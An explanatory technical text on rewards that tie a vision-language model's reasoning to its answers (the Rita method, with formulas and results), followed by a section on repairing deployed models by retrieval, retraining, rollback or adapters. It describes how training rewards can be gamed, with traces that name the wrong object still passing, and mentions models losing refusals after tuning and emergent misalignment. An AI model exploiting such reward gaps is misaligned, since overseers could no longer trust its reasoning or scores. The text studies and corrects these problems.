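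Training with this reward can make such mismatches more common. When Sun and colleagues retrained an earlier system, UniVG-R1, the share of test cases with a correct box but the wrong object name rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. Of the boxes the system newly got right, 15.8% had the wrong name.

Their own method, Rita, adds two rewards. After the model writes a trace $T$ about the photo and request $x$, the training software replaces its answer with the correct one, $a^\star$, and calculates the average probability that the model assigns to its $L$ tokens:

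$$R_{\mathrm{think}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\pi(a_t^\star \mid x, T, a_{<t}^\star)$$

The consistency reward combines this score with the quality of the box that the model actually drew:

$$R_{\mathrm{cons}} = (\mathrm{IoU} - 0.1)\,R_{\mathrm{think}}$$

Suppose two responses draw the same box, with an IoU of 0.8, but their thinking scores are 0.9 and 0.2. Under the usual reward, both receive 0.8. Under the new rewards, they receive 2.33 and 1.14, excluding the separate formatting reward. But the penalty for good reasoning followed by a bad box is weak. If a response has a thinking score of 0.9 and its box misses completely, the consistency reward subtracts only 0.09, so the response still gets 0.81 in total.

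The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results on ordinary requests, such as a chair to sit on, and unusual ones, such as a chair to stand on while changing a bulb.

| Rewards | Correct name, ordinary | Correct name and box, ordinary | Correct name, unusual | Correct name and box, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU only | 83.7% | 61.4% | 71.5% | 54.4% |
| IoU and thinking | 85.1% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
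| IoU, thinking and consistency | 86.6% | 63.7% | 75.0% | 56.5% |

The model became more accurate, but it is unclear whether its thoughts and answers agreed more often. With all the rewards, it drew a correct box for 67.9% of ordinary requests and 62.4% of unusual ones. Subtracting the cases where the name was also correct leaves 4.2% and 5.9% where the box was correct but the name was wrong. The average is about 5%, almost the same as for UniVG-R1 after training with the ordinary reward. The two systems were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't show whether the new rewards reduced drift.

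Sun and colleagues also took the object's name from the final answer and did not grade the reasoning, so a trace could describe the wrong object and still pass if the answer named the right one.

Rita requires an extra pass through the model for every training response, which takes more time and memory. It also needs correct answers, so outdated labels would reward reasoning that supports the old rule. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Rita does not ensure the reasoning uses specific details in the image.

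### Repairing a model after deployment

If a guideline changes, retrieval is usually the quickest fix, because the team only has to supply the new document. It may not improve accuracy, since search tools sometimes lowered it in Guan and colleagues' medical tests. The old guideline also stays in the model's weights, so the team should check that the model follows the new document when the two conflict.

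Retraining on relabelled cases can replace the old rule itself. It takes longer and may damage other abilities, so the team should choose the training settings by testing whether the model follows the new rule and keeps its other abilities. Rolling back to an earlier version would not help, because every version from before the change learned the old rule.

Rollback is a better choice when tuning has damaged the model. It restores all the earlier behaviour, including behaviour nobody tested, but discards everything useful the model has learned since. A hospital can roll back only if it saved the earlier weights or the provider still offers that version. Retrieval does little to repair this kind of damage, because retrieving a document about blood pressure will not restore the model's refusals. Retraining may work if the damage is shallow, as when Wang and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment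 with only 200 benign examples.

Adapters are useful in both situations if the team has kept the original weights unchanged. Removing a harmful adapter restores the original model exactly. A team can also keep separate adapters for the old and new guidelines, which helps if an earlier rule is reinstated or someone needs to interpret old records. But the software has to choose the right adapter for each case, and the team has to test each new adapter separately.

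*HyperRepair* corrects a model that has already lost general abilities. It keeps the tuned weights frozen and adds a second path beside them that adjusts the outputs when needed. Switching this path off restores the tuned model's original predictions, so the repair is easy to undo. This is valuable because other repairs can fail. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging the weights of two models did not solve forgetting, and merging also failed for Huang and colleagues.

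Sometimes the world has changed and retraining has also damaged the model. If a hospital tunes its model on the new threshold of 130 and the model stops refusing harmful requests, rollback restores the refusals but brings back the errors on patients with readings between 130 and 139. The hospital could return to the old version, supply the new guideline through retrieval, and retrain more gently before releasing another update.
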